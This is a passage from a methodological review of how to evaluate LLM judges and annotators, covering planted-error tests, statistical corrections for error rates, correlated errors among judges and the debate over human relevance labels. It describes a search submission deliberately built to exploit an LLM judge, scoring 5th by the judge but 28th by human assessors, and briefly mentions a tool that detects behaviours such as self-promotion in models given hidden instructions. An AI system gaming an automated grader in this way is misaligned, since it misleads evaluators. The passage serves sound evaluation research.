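4. **Test the difference.** With d for the annotator's advantage probability minus the judge's, s for the standard deviation of this difference across items and n for the number of items, the evaluator calculates t = (d − ε)/(s/√n). The judge wins if t is low enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.
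5. **Repeat for every annotator.** After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

To compare judges with one another, Calderon and colleagues use the average of a judge's advantage probabilities over all the annotators.

The study covered six language models and ten datasets. GPT-4o, given no examples, won against all four trained annotators on yes-or-no questions about climate articles, with an average advantage probability of 0.92. Without examples, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries, but two passed on SummEval after seeing four sample answers. Results also differed by criterion. On photographs of skin lesions, the models could stand in for an annotator on colour but did poorly on shape.

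The cost parameter, ε, strongly affects the outcome. With ε below 0.05, the models that Calderon and colleagues compared failed on nearly every dataset, and with ε above 0.3 they passed on nearly every one. A pass also doesn't mean that the judge is as good as a person. Suppose a judge does better than each of three experts on 10% of 150 items, worse on 20% and equally well on the rest. Then d, the difference between those two percentages, is 0.1, and the judge passes with ε = 0.2. ε is set highest for experts, whose labels are the most valuable. Calderon and colleagues defend this on grounds of cost and ask researchers to justify their choice. That is fair, but a reader should check the value of ε before relying on a pass.

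Careless annotators also make the test easier to pass, because a judge can represent the group better than one of its members does. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how well the annotators agreed, and use a smaller ε and more items when agreement is low. The result also depends on who the annotators are, since a judge that passes with crowdworkers may fail with experts.

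### A flaw that all three annotators miss

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge reaches the highest possible advantage probability, 1, by repeating the annotators' majority vote on every item. So a judge gains nothing by finding flaws that all the annotators missed.

Suppose three experts label 100 summaries, 30 of which are flawed. All three mark the same 10 and overlook the other 20. Whichever expert the evaluator leaves out, the remaining two agree on everything, so the results are the same for all three:

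| Judge | Flaws found | Ties with the left-out expert | Losses | Advantage probability | Result with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marks all 30 flaws** | 30 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | Fails |
| **Repeats the experts' labels** | 10 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | Passes |
| **Marks nothing** | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | Passes |

The perfect judge loses on each of the 20 flaws that the experts missed. Its d is 0.20, so t is 0 and it fails. The judge that marks nothing has a d of 0.10 and a t of about −3.3, which is a clear pass. (For the judge that repeats the experts' labels, the formula would divide by zero, but its d of 0 is plainly below ε.)

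Calderon and colleagues recognise that a judge can pass by always giving the most common label. On SummEval's ratings of factual consistency, people gave 89% of summaries the top score. Mistral 7B also gave most summaries the top score and was the only model to pass on this criterion, although its ratings across all of SummEval hardly correlated with the human ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting items more heavily the rarer their majority label is. In the example, this lowers the advantage probability of the judge that marks nothing to 0.50, so it fails. The perfect judge's rises to 0.89, but it still narrowly fails because the weights come from the same labels, in which the 20 summaries with overlooked flaws are labelled flawless.

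A perfect judge does better on this test when annotators miss different flaws. Suppose each of the three catches 60% of flaws, independently of the others. On a flawed summary, the perfect judge beats the left-out annotator if she misses the flaw and the other two catch it (probability 0.4 × 0.6² = 14%). It loses only if all three miss the flaw (0.4³ = 6%). But if each catches 90% of the easy half of the flaws and 30% of the hard half, the perfect judge wins on 7% of flawed summaries and loses on 17%. The average catch rate is 60% in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell from that rate alone whether the test is safe to use.

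For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to items that a single annotator marked, since she may notice something that the majority doesn't. This would also help when one annotator marks a flaw that the others missed, but not when everyone missed it. Her false alarms would get extra weight too, so it makes sense to show the other annotators her evidence first.

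If the evaluator has reliable true labels, she can use them in place of the remaining annotators' labels. Calderon and colleagues propose this version, with ε = 0, for exams with an answer key, but it would also work with flaws she planted herself. If the 30 flaws in the example were planted, the perfect judge would beat each expert on 20 summaries and tie on 80, so it would pass. The judge that repeats the experts' labels would tie on all 100 and show no advantage. The judge that marks nothing would lose on 10 and fail.

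## Estimating error rates when both sides err

An evaluator who plants a flaw knows it is there, even if every annotator overlooks it. The evaluator can use items with planted flaws to measure how often the judge and the annotators each miss flaws, then use those rates to correct the figures for other items. Some statistical methods can estimate the error rates without any items whose correct labels are known, but they rely on stronger assumptions about how judges and annotators make mistakes.

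### Answers that a program can check

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench*, a set of 350 tests for judges, from questions whose answers a program can check, so the labels don't depend on annotators. They gave GPT-4o difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each. When it answered a question correctly once and wrongly another time, they paired the two answers and asked judges to pick the correct one. The errors occurred naturally, and because both answers came from the same model, style offers few clues about which is correct.

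Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order swapped. It got credit only if it chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 57% with the better of two prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 81%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current judges.

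Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, measured against a 50% baseline. That baseline fits a judge that guesses once and keeps its choice when the order of the answers changes. A judge that guessed separately for each order would pick the correct answer both times in only 25% of pairs, so the scoring is harsher than their description suggests.

A judge's score also depends on which model's mistakes it checks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45% when Tan and colleagues built the pairs from its own answers instead of another model's. An error rate measured on one model's outputs may therefore be wrong for another model's, especially the judge's own.

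Even when an answer can be checked, the result isn't always certain. Tan and colleagues found that automatic checks had rejected some correct answers because of their format, and removed those cases. Answer keys can be doubtful too. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had clinicians answer 319 medical exam questions, and the clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each. Individual clinicians matched the answer key on only 51% to 59% of their questions. On 97 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered chose the key's answer.

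Recchia and colleagues picked questions that were hard for a version of GPT-4, whose answers contradicted the answer key on 80% of them. Selecting questions this way also tends to include those where the key is wrong. Most of the clinicians had trained in Britain and the exam was American, which may explain other differences. The researchers couldn't tell which side was right on the 97 questions, so they left them out of the results.

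### Errors planted on purpose

A medical summary has no answer key, but an evaluator can take summaries she believes are flawless and change a dose in some of them. The judge's sensitivity to this kind of flaw is the share of changed doses it flags. She can measure the annotators' sensitivity by giving them the same summaries.

*FindTheFlaws* contains several sets of planted errors. For one set, GPT-4 inserted mistakes into experts' worked solutions, mainly in mathematics and science. Recchia and colleagues then checked each altered solution by hand. They kept only 95 of the 187 questions, because some original solutions were already faulty or too brief to verify, and some of the inserted errors made little sense. Among those 95, four altered solutions still reached the right answer.

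For another set, experts rewrote most of GPT-4's drafts so that the errors would fool a non-expert who could search the internet. For a third set, GPT-4 added bugs to computer programs, and the researchers kept only the programs that then failed their tests. This method is the most reliable because the failed tests confirm that the planted error exists.

Planting flaws in summaries measures a judge's sensitivity more reliably than its specificity. When the judge flags an unchanged summary, the evaluator counts a false alarm, but the summary may contain a natural flaw that nobody has noticed.

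Something similar happened when Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom, the Anthropic tool that looks for unwanted behaviour. They gave a model hidden instructions to show one of ten odd behaviours, and compared 50 of its conversations with 50 from the same model without the instructions. Bloom gave clearly higher rates for the instructed model on every behaviour except self-promotion. They read the transcripts and found that the model promoted itself about as often without the instructions. If they were right, the comparison group also showed the behaviour, and the judge had made no mistake.

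In this test, the true label is known only for each group of conversations. An instructed model may still behave well in some of them, so the test doesn't measure the judge's sensitivity on single transcripts. The result also depends on the model that conducts the conversations. When GPT-5 conducted them for one behaviour, the average scores of the instructed and uninstructed models differed by about 1 point, compared with about 6 when the other models did.

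### How far planted errors resemble natural ones

A planted error such as a changed dose contradicts one line of the record. A natural error may be harder to catch, such as a conclusion that follows from page 6 but not from page 31. If planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, the evaluator will overestimate the judge's sensitivity and underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose a judge marks 12% of summaries as flawed and raises no false alarms. If it catches 90% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones, the evaluator will conclude that about 13% of the summaries are flawed, when the real figure is 20%.

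Selection can also make planted errors too hard. Recchia and colleagues kept only the buggy programs that GPT-4 had judged correct. These programs are a demanding test, but GPT-4's error rate on them would greatly exaggerate how often it misses bugs in general.

The choice of flawless items also matters. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) studies programs that look for bad arguments. An argument about the climate that appeals to a climatologist's authority can be sound, even though it resembles a fallacious appeal to a talk-show host. Among 183 items sampled from the non-fallacious class of four existing datasets, annotators found only 3 sound lookalikes of this kind.

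Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model write non-fallacious items that resemble fallacies. A classifier trained on one of the datasets flagged 16.6% of its ordinary non-fallacious items but 58.9% of the new lookalikes, so its specificity was 83% on the ordinary items and 41% on the lookalikes. The lower figure shows a weakness, but the higher one is a better guide to the classifier's performance on text where such lookalikes are rare.

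Singh and colleagues also checked whether the classifier was reacting to machine-written text. The same model wrote a second set of arguments on the same topics, each using a different pattern of reasoning from the original fallacy. The classifier labelled 85.9% of these with the pattern they used and only 0.4% with the original one, so it was responding to the pattern of reasoning, whether or not the argument used that pattern correctly.

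An evaluator who uses a model to plant errors can apply this idea by having the same model rewrite some sentences without adding errors, then checking whether the judge marks those too. If it does, the judge may be reacting to the rewriting rather than to the errors.

### Correcting a judge's raw rate

Once the evaluator has a judge's sensitivity and specificity, she can correct the share of outputs that it marks. A judge marks some flawed outputs correctly and some flawless ones by mistake:

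share marked = (flaw rate × sensitivity) + (1 − flaw rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the flaw rate gives:

flaw rate = (share marked + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978. (Lee and colleagues count a correct response as positive, so their sensitivity is specificity here, and the reverse.)

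Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and 2,000 of 10,000 summaries are flawed. It flags 1,400 of the flawed summaries and 800 of the others, or 22% of all summaries. The formula gives (0.22 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.12/0.60 = 20%, which matches the true rate.

The raw rate is close in this case only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. If 5% of a system's summaries were flawed, the same judge would mark 13% as flawed, and if 60% were flawed, it would mark 46%. The raw rate is therefore too high for good systems and too low for bad ones, and the difference between any two systems shrinks to 60% of its real size.

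The correction also magnifies uncertainty. With m for the share marked, p for the flaw rate, N for the number of outputs that the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of flawed and flawless items used to measure sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp):

variance = [m(1 − m)/N + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

If people label 200 random summaries to measure the judge's error rates, about 40 of them will be flawed and 160 flawless. The estimate of 20% then has a 95% margin of error of about 7.9 percentage points. Having the judge label a million summaries instead of 10,000 would reduce the margin only to 7.8 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample and then collecting more flawed or flawless items, whichever would reduce the uncertainty most.

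The evaluator could also ignore the judge and report the flaw rate in the 200 labelled summaries, with a margin of only 5.5 points. The correction's margin is wider because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, and not to estimate the flaw rate directly.

### Omissions in the calibration labels

Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth. If those labels omit flaws, the correction can make a good estimate worse. Judge A, the perfect judge from the earlier example, marks 200 of 1,000 summaries, and its raw rate of 20% is correct. The annotators mark only 120 of the 200. Against their labels, the judge's sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 800/880, or 90.9%. The formula then gives (0.20 + 0.909 − 1)/(1 + 0.909 − 1) = 12%, which is the annotators' rate.

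This is true of any judge. If the calibration labels represent the full set, the formula gives the rate the annotators would have found had they labeled the full set themselves. It corrects for the judge's disagreements with the annotators, but not for the annotators' own mistakes.

The correction for human error in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, by Choi and colleagues, can avoid this if the evaluator knows the annotators' error rates, perhaps from planted flaws. Let x be the number of flawed items that the judge marks, and y the number of flawless ones that it marks. If the judge's and annotators' errors are conditionally independent, then:

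both mark = (annotators' sensitivity × x) + (1 − annotators' specificity) × y

only the judge marks = (1 − annotators' sensitivity) × x + (annotators' specificity × y)

With an annotator sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 100%, judge A's table gives 120 = 0.6x, so x = 200. Then 80 = 0.4 × 200 + y, so y = 0. The annotators' 120 marks are 60% of all flaws, so there are 200 flaws. The correction therefore gives the right result, that judge A caught every flaw and raised no false alarms.

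The results for the four judges in that example are:

| Judge | Both mark | Only judge marks | Flaws found, by the formula | False alarms, by the formula | Flaws really found | Real false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 120 | 80 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| **B** | 120 | 0 | 200 | −80 | 120 | 0 |
| **C** | 72 | 48 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| **D** | 120 | 80 | 200 | 0 | 120 | 80 |

Judge D has the same counts as judge A, so the formula wrongly rates it as perfect too. D finds exactly the flaws that the annotators find, so its misses are fully dependent on theirs. Judge B has the same dependence, but the formula returns −80 false alarms for it. An evaluator can tell from that impossible count that an assumption has failed, but can't tell from D's result.

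An evaluator can plant flaws to check whether the judge and the annotators tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the judge catches 80 of 100 planted flaws and the annotators catch 60. If their misses were unrelated, both would catch about 48 of the same flaws. If both catch 58, they tend to miss the same ones, and a correction that assumes unrelated misses will make the judge look too good. This checks only misses, and only for the kinds of flaw that were planted.

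The result also depends on the assumed human error rates. If annotators catch 75% of planted flaws because those are easy, but only 60% of real ones, using 75% in the formula gives judge A 160 correct marks and 40 false alarms. Choi and colleagues derive this correction but don't test it on real annotators. They add that without known human error rates, it is generally impossible to identify the true accuracy from a single label per output.

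### Counting the unknowns

Counting the unknowns shows why. With one judge, one annotator and one set of summaries, there are five: the flaw rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. The two-by-two table has four counts, but the total fixes the fourth, so it supplies only three equations. Many different explanations therefore fit the same table. Judge A's table fits both of these perfectly:

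- 20% of the summaries are flawed, the judge is perfect, and the annotators miss 40% of the flaws.
- 12% of the summaries are flawed, the annotators are perfect, and the judge raises 80 false alarms.

One solution is to assume that neither side raises false alarms, which fixes both specificities at 100% and leaves three unknowns for three equations. Ecologists use the same reasoning in **capture-recapture**. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later check what share of a new catch has tags.

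Suppose an annotator finds 30 flaws and a judge finds 40, and 20 are the same. The judge found 20 of the annotator's 30 flaws, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all flaws, its 40 finds imply a total of 60:

total flaws = (30 × 40) / 20 = 60

Together the two found 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 different flaws. The estimated total is 60, so about 10 remain that neither marked. With counts this small, the true total could easily be anywhere from 50 to about 71.

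False alarms make this estimate too high, and flaws that both the judge and the annotator tend to miss make it too low. If 10 of the judge's 40 marks were false alarms that the annotator didn't share, the real total would be about 30 × 30/20 = 45, rather than 60. Now suppose there are 200 flaws, and the judge and annotator each catch 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half. Each finds 120, they share 90, and the formula gives 160. For judge B, which finds the same 120 flaws as the annotators, the formula gives 120, as if no flaws had been missed.

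*FindTheFlaws* allows a rough calculation with real reviewers. Two doctors read 2,383 sentences from model-written arguments about surgery. Both found a serious problem in 598 sentences, and only one did in 479. The published counts don't show how the 479 divide between the doctors, but the estimate of flawed sentences both missed is largest if they divide evenly, at 239.5²/598, or about 96. By that estimate, up to 7% of the 1,306 sentences neither doctor marked could be flawed. The real number could be higher if both doctors overlooked the same subtle errors, or lower if some of the 479 marks were mistakes.

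### Adding a second set of items or a third rater

In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter proposed another solution, which allows for false alarms. The judge and annotator also label a second set of items with a different flaw rate. This adds three equations but only one unknown, provided that both sides' sensitivity and specificity stay the same. There are then six equations for six unknowns.

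Suppose half of a second set of 1,000 summaries are flawed. Judge A marks 500 summaries as flawed, and the annotators mark 300 of those. If the annotators were perfect, the judge's specificity would be 91% in the first set and 500/700, or 71%, in the second. The method assumes that specificity is the same in both sets, which rules out perfect annotators. A perfect judge and annotators who catch 60% of flaws would fit both sets.

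The assumption that error rates are constant is often doubtful for language models' outputs. For example, using the earlier fluent and clumsy systems as the two sets would give misleading results, because the annotators missed more of the fluent system's flaws.

Hui and Walter's method also needs conditional independence. If judge D again repeats the annotators' marks and also marks 10% of the flawless summaries, it marks 350 summaries in the second set. If the annotators were perfect, the judge's specificity would be 91% in one set and 93% in the other. These figures are so close that the method would estimate that the annotators miss hardly any flaws, when in fact they and the judge both miss the same 40%.

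A third rater is the other common addition. It raises the number of unknowns to seven, and the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no labels supply seven equations. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a procedure for such data that works with any number of raters:

1. Make a first guess about each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate each rater's error rates.
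3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is flawed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates are that 20% of summaries are flawed, that a judge catches 90% of flaws and marks 10% of flawless summaries, and that two annotators each catch 60% and mark 2%. For a summary that only the judge marked, the odds of a flaw are:

(0.2/0.8) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.98)² = 0.37, or a probability of 27%

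A majority vote would count this summary as flawless, while the procedure gives it a 27% probability of being flawed and uses that fraction in the next round. If one annotator had also marked it, the probability would be 96%. A mark from a rater who makes few false alarms therefore carries more weight.

The procedure is useful when raters differ in skill, but it infers the truth only from their pattern of agreement. If all three raters usually overlook the same kind of flaw, it treats summaries with that flaw as flawless.

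### Nine judges and about two independent votes

An evaluator might try to meet the requirement for a third rater by adding more automated judges, since they are cheap to add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such judges are. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another. The test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and each item had labels from 100 people. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

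To measure independence, Kohli calculated the average correlation between two judges' errors, r, and used a formula from survey statistics for k judges:

effective number of votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

On MNLI, the main dataset, the correlation r was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

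All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% expected if their errors were independent. The best single judge did about as well as the majority, at 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but an evaluator would need reliable labels to know which judge was best.

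Choosing models from different developers helped little. The strongest correlation in errors was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason step by step made the judges' errors more alike. Dawid and Skene's procedure didn't solve the problem either. It scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below the majority vote, and 89.5% on another dataset, where the majority vote scored 88.7%.

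Part of the correlation may come from the human labels. If nine perfect judges checked the 1,000 summaries whose annotators missed 80 flaws, they would all be marked wrong on the same 80, and the formula would count them as one vote. People also disagreed about many of Kohli's items, so several judges may have shared a reasonable minority view.

Two results from Kohli make these explanations less likely. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, a set of paired answers with a fixed correct choice, they were worth 1.99. The evidence for shared errors is therefore fairly strong, at least for these nine models and for short classification tasks.

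Three judges can therefore provide enough equations to solve for the error rates even when their errors aren't independent enough for the estimates to be reliable. Combining judges with people may work better, since their errors are less likely to have the same cause, but developers often adjust judges to imitate people, which can lead both to make the same errors. It makes sense to test any combination on planted flaws before relying on the estimates.

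### A few human labels and many automated ones

**Prediction-powered inference** avoids assumptions about independence. The evaluator starts with the judge's flaw rate on a large set, then adds the average difference between human and judge on a small random sample:

estimate = (judge's rate on the large set) + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge marks 22% of 10,000 summaries as containing errors. In a random sample of 200 more, it marks 44 and people mark 40. To estimate the error rate, we add the difference between the human and judge rates in the sample to the judge's original rate: 22% + (20% − 22%) = 20%. The judge can be lenient, strict or badly calibrated without biasing this estimate, because the sample measures its average error directly.

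Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, explain how to improve the estimate by averaging it with the people's rate on the sample. A more informative judge gets more weight. For the judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, the best weight is about 0.55. The 95% margins for a flaw rate of 20%, each using 200 human labels, are:

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
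|---|---|
| **Human labels alone** | ±5.5 |
| **Judge's rate corrected for sensitivity and specificity** | ±7.9 |
| **Prediction-powered inference** | ±5.2 |
| **The same with the best weight** | ±4.5 |

With the best weight, combining the judge's output with the 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 300 human labels alone would give. If the evaluator knows that weight, the weighted estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. In practice she has to estimate the weight, which adds some uncertainty when there are few labels.

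### Why a judge may save at most half of the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than this weighted estimate for yes-or-no labels if it uses only the labels and ignores the content of the outputs. With unlimited automated labels, the judge multiplies the value of the human labels by at most:

1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. They show that r² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth on at least half of the items, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. The factor is then at most 2, so the evaluator still needs at least half as many human labels as without the judge.

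A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a large saving. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flawed and the judge is wrong about 10% of answers. If the judge finds every flaw, it raises as many false alarms as there are flaws, so half of its marks are wrong. Then r² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If its errors are half misses and half false alarms, the factor is only 1.25.

The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. It matters less when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many errors as the evaluated model could raise the factor to 4. They also tested real judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below 2. Using the judge's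 probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat.

Newer models don't necessarily save more labels than the ones in those experiments, which date from 2024 and earlier. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, and calculated whether correcting a judge's raw rate would need fewer human labels than checking answers by hand alone. It would for only 6 of 56 pairs of judge and judged model on text questions, and for none on questions with images.

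The best case was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, where each human label was as informative as 1.45 labels used without a judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking by hand. These figures are for the correction based on sensitivity and specificity, so weighted prediction-powered inference should do better. They also assume that the judge is measured on an ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers, and an evaluator would first have to find that mix.

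These savings don't make the human labels more accurate. For judge A, prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's correct figure of 20%, subtracts the 8-point gap between the judge and the annotators, and returns the annotators' 12%. More automated labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

Dorner and colleagues note that their results also apply to crowdworkers, so an evaluator can treat ordinary annotators as the judge and a careful expert's labels as the truth. Suppose the annotators mark 12% of 1,000 summaries as flawed, and in a random sample of 100, the expert marks 8 more summaries than they did. The estimated share of flawed summaries is then 20%, with a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with about 8 points using the expert's 100 labels alone. The sample has to include summaries that nobody marked, and the estimate is still too low if the expert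 also misses some of the flaws in them.

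## Should human labels remain the standard?

Every method so far has relied on labels that the evaluator trusts, usually supplied by people. Researchers disagree about whether people have to supply them. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, and Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, hold that people's labels define what an evaluation of a search system measures. Researchers who correct published labels, as Nahum and colleagues did, treat a label as a measurement of something that exists whether or not anyone noticed it. Dietz also favours having experts decide what matters and an automated judge look for it in the outputs.

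### The claim that a judge can replace assessors

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised two early worries about letting language models label documents: that models aren't people, and that an evaluation becomes circular if the same kind of model both finds and grades the documents.

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested the idea at TREC on 77 submissions from 19 teams. They used UMBRELA, a program that asks GPT-4o to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. On 27 queries, TREC's assessors also graded the passages without any help from the model. Upadhyay and colleagues scored every submission with each set of grades, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant passages near the top of the first 20 results. The two rankings had a Kendall's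 tau of 0.89, and the researchers concluded that UMBRELA's grades can replace manual ones for comparing systems. (Soboroff is one of the study's eight authors, although it cites his earlier paper as the opposing view.)

They don't claim that individual grades match. Within individual queries, tau averaged only 0.55, and UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. It gave its top grade to 384 passages that the assessors graded one step lower, while both gave the top grade to 263.

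### The replies to UMBRELA

Clarke and Dietz point out that weak systems make a ranking easy to reproduce. Among the 20 best submissions, tau fell to 0.51, which means the two sets of grades put roughly one pair in four in opposite orders. Researchers who want to beat the best existing system care most about that part of the ranking. But any two sets of labels agree less about systems that are close in quality, and Upadhyay and colleagues did not have a second assessor grade the same queries, so it is unknown whether two people would have agreed more.

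Clarke's team provided stronger evidence by building a submission to exploit such a judge. The team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and submitted them in the resulting order. The submission ranked 5th with UMBRELA's grades and 28th with the assessors'.

Developers could cause the same problem in good faith. Clarke and Dietz simulated this by re-sorting the results of every submission by UMBRELA's own grades. Re-sorting consistently improved the systems according to the assessors' grades, so developers have a good reason to do it. But it also made UMBRELA a worse guide to quality. Among the best 60 submissions, Kendall's tau between its ranking and the human one fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve submissions scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors'.

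This is a good argument for keeping the grader independent of the systems, but a weaker one for using human graders in particular. If developers could sort their results by the assessors' grades, those grades would inflate their systems' scores too. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation only, but add that this may not be enough, because different models learn from much of the same text. Kohli's nine judges shared many errors, which lends some support to this concern.

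### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff argues more generally that a system loses points wherever it departs from an evaluation's answer key, even if the system is right and the key is wrong. If GPT-4o writes the key, GPT-4o itself will get a perfect score and a better model will score lower.

Soboroff had seen an extreme case in 2001, when he and two colleagues picked documents at random from TREC's pools and counted them as relevant. Scored against these labels, the best systems looked like the worst. The random choice favoured documents many systems had retrieved, while the best systems stood out by finding documents others missed.

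Soboroff admits that a key written by people has the same ceiling. Assessors make mistakes, and a system that found relevant documents they had missed would score too low. He prefers people because search systems are supposed to understand documents as well as people do, which makes human performance the ideal. He adds that anyone who had a model with better judgement than people could use it as the search system. That isn't always practical, because a judge may cost too much to run on every search or may have information that the search system lacks, as *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* notes.

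Whether an assessor's label should be the standard depends on who the assessor is. At TREC, the person who invented a search topic traditionally labels its documents and knows what she wanted to find. In the 2024 test, the queries came from Bing's search logs, so the assessors had to guess what a stranger meant. One query asked why cancer rates are higher on the east coast. An assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, while UMBRELA graded it irrelevant. Upadhyay and colleagues agree with UMBRELA, and the person who typed the query probably would too.

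Soboroff, Clarke and Dietz are right that relevance means relevance to people. But an assessor who labels results for someone else's query is only estimating their relevance to that person, and evidence about what the searcher wanted can show that the estimate is wrong.

### Flaws that exist whether or not anyone notices

Whether a dose is wrong doesn't depend on what anyone wanted. If the record gives 50 mg and a summary gives 500 mg, the summary is wrong even if every annotator passes it, and the record is enough reason to overrule their labels. Soboroff makes a similar exception for standardised exams and complex mathematics problems, where the correct answers don't come from the people who take the test.

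He dismisses reports of "super-human" performance on benchmarks as measurement error, citing a news story about the fact-checking program SAFE as one example. This objection doesn't fit SAFE, because its developers based the claim on a review of the cases where it disagreed with crowdworkers. A score against the crowdworkers' labels could not have shown that SAFE outperformed them.

Evidence can overrule a label only if somebody reads the evidence correctly, and a judge may be no better at this than the annotators. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions with full answers, and added 40 questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered them, and experts marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges and had to pick the correct answer from pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Some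 of their kappas with the experts were:

| Judge | Could answer the question: no reference | Could answer: expert's reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: judge's own answer as reference | Could not answer: expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| **Phi 4** | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
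| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

When the judges had no reference answer, they agreed with the experts much less on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. Giving them an expert's reference answer restored most of the lost agreement. On the questions each model couldn't answer, even the small Qwen model with a reference answer agreed with the experts far more than GPT-4o did without one.

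The benefit of references is probably somewhat overstated, because the experts marked with the same reference answers. If a reference contained a mistake, the experts and the judge could both follow it, and the comparison would count this as agreement. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones can answer more questions, but they probably still have the same weakness on questions they can't answer.

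A model can write the reference answers, but a person has to verify that they are correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa for marking single answers was 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had verified them. It was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

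In a few cases, a judge identified the reference as wrong and marked a correct answer as correct. An evaluator who scored the judge against that reference would have counted this as a mistake.

### When "the annotators missed it" becomes an excuse

The view that evidence can overrule labels is easy to abuse. Whenever a judge marks something that the annotators left unmarked, its developer can claim that the annotators missed it. If the developer never has to check, no number of false alarms could count against the judge. In the earlier example, judges A and D each marked 80 summaries that the annotators had passed. All 80 of judge D's were false alarms, but its developer could say the annotators were wrong about them as easily as judge A's developer could.

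A few well-chosen examples don't prove the claim either. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a passage that gave clues about the Roman general Marius without naming him. UMBRELA correctly connected it to a query about Marius, while the assessor graded it irrelevant. But UMBRELA also made a more debatable choice when it gave its top grade to a passage about recycling batteries and light bulbs for a query about electronic devices. Overall, they found that UMBRELA drew unwarranted inferences more often than the assessors did, so the Marius example alone would be misleading.

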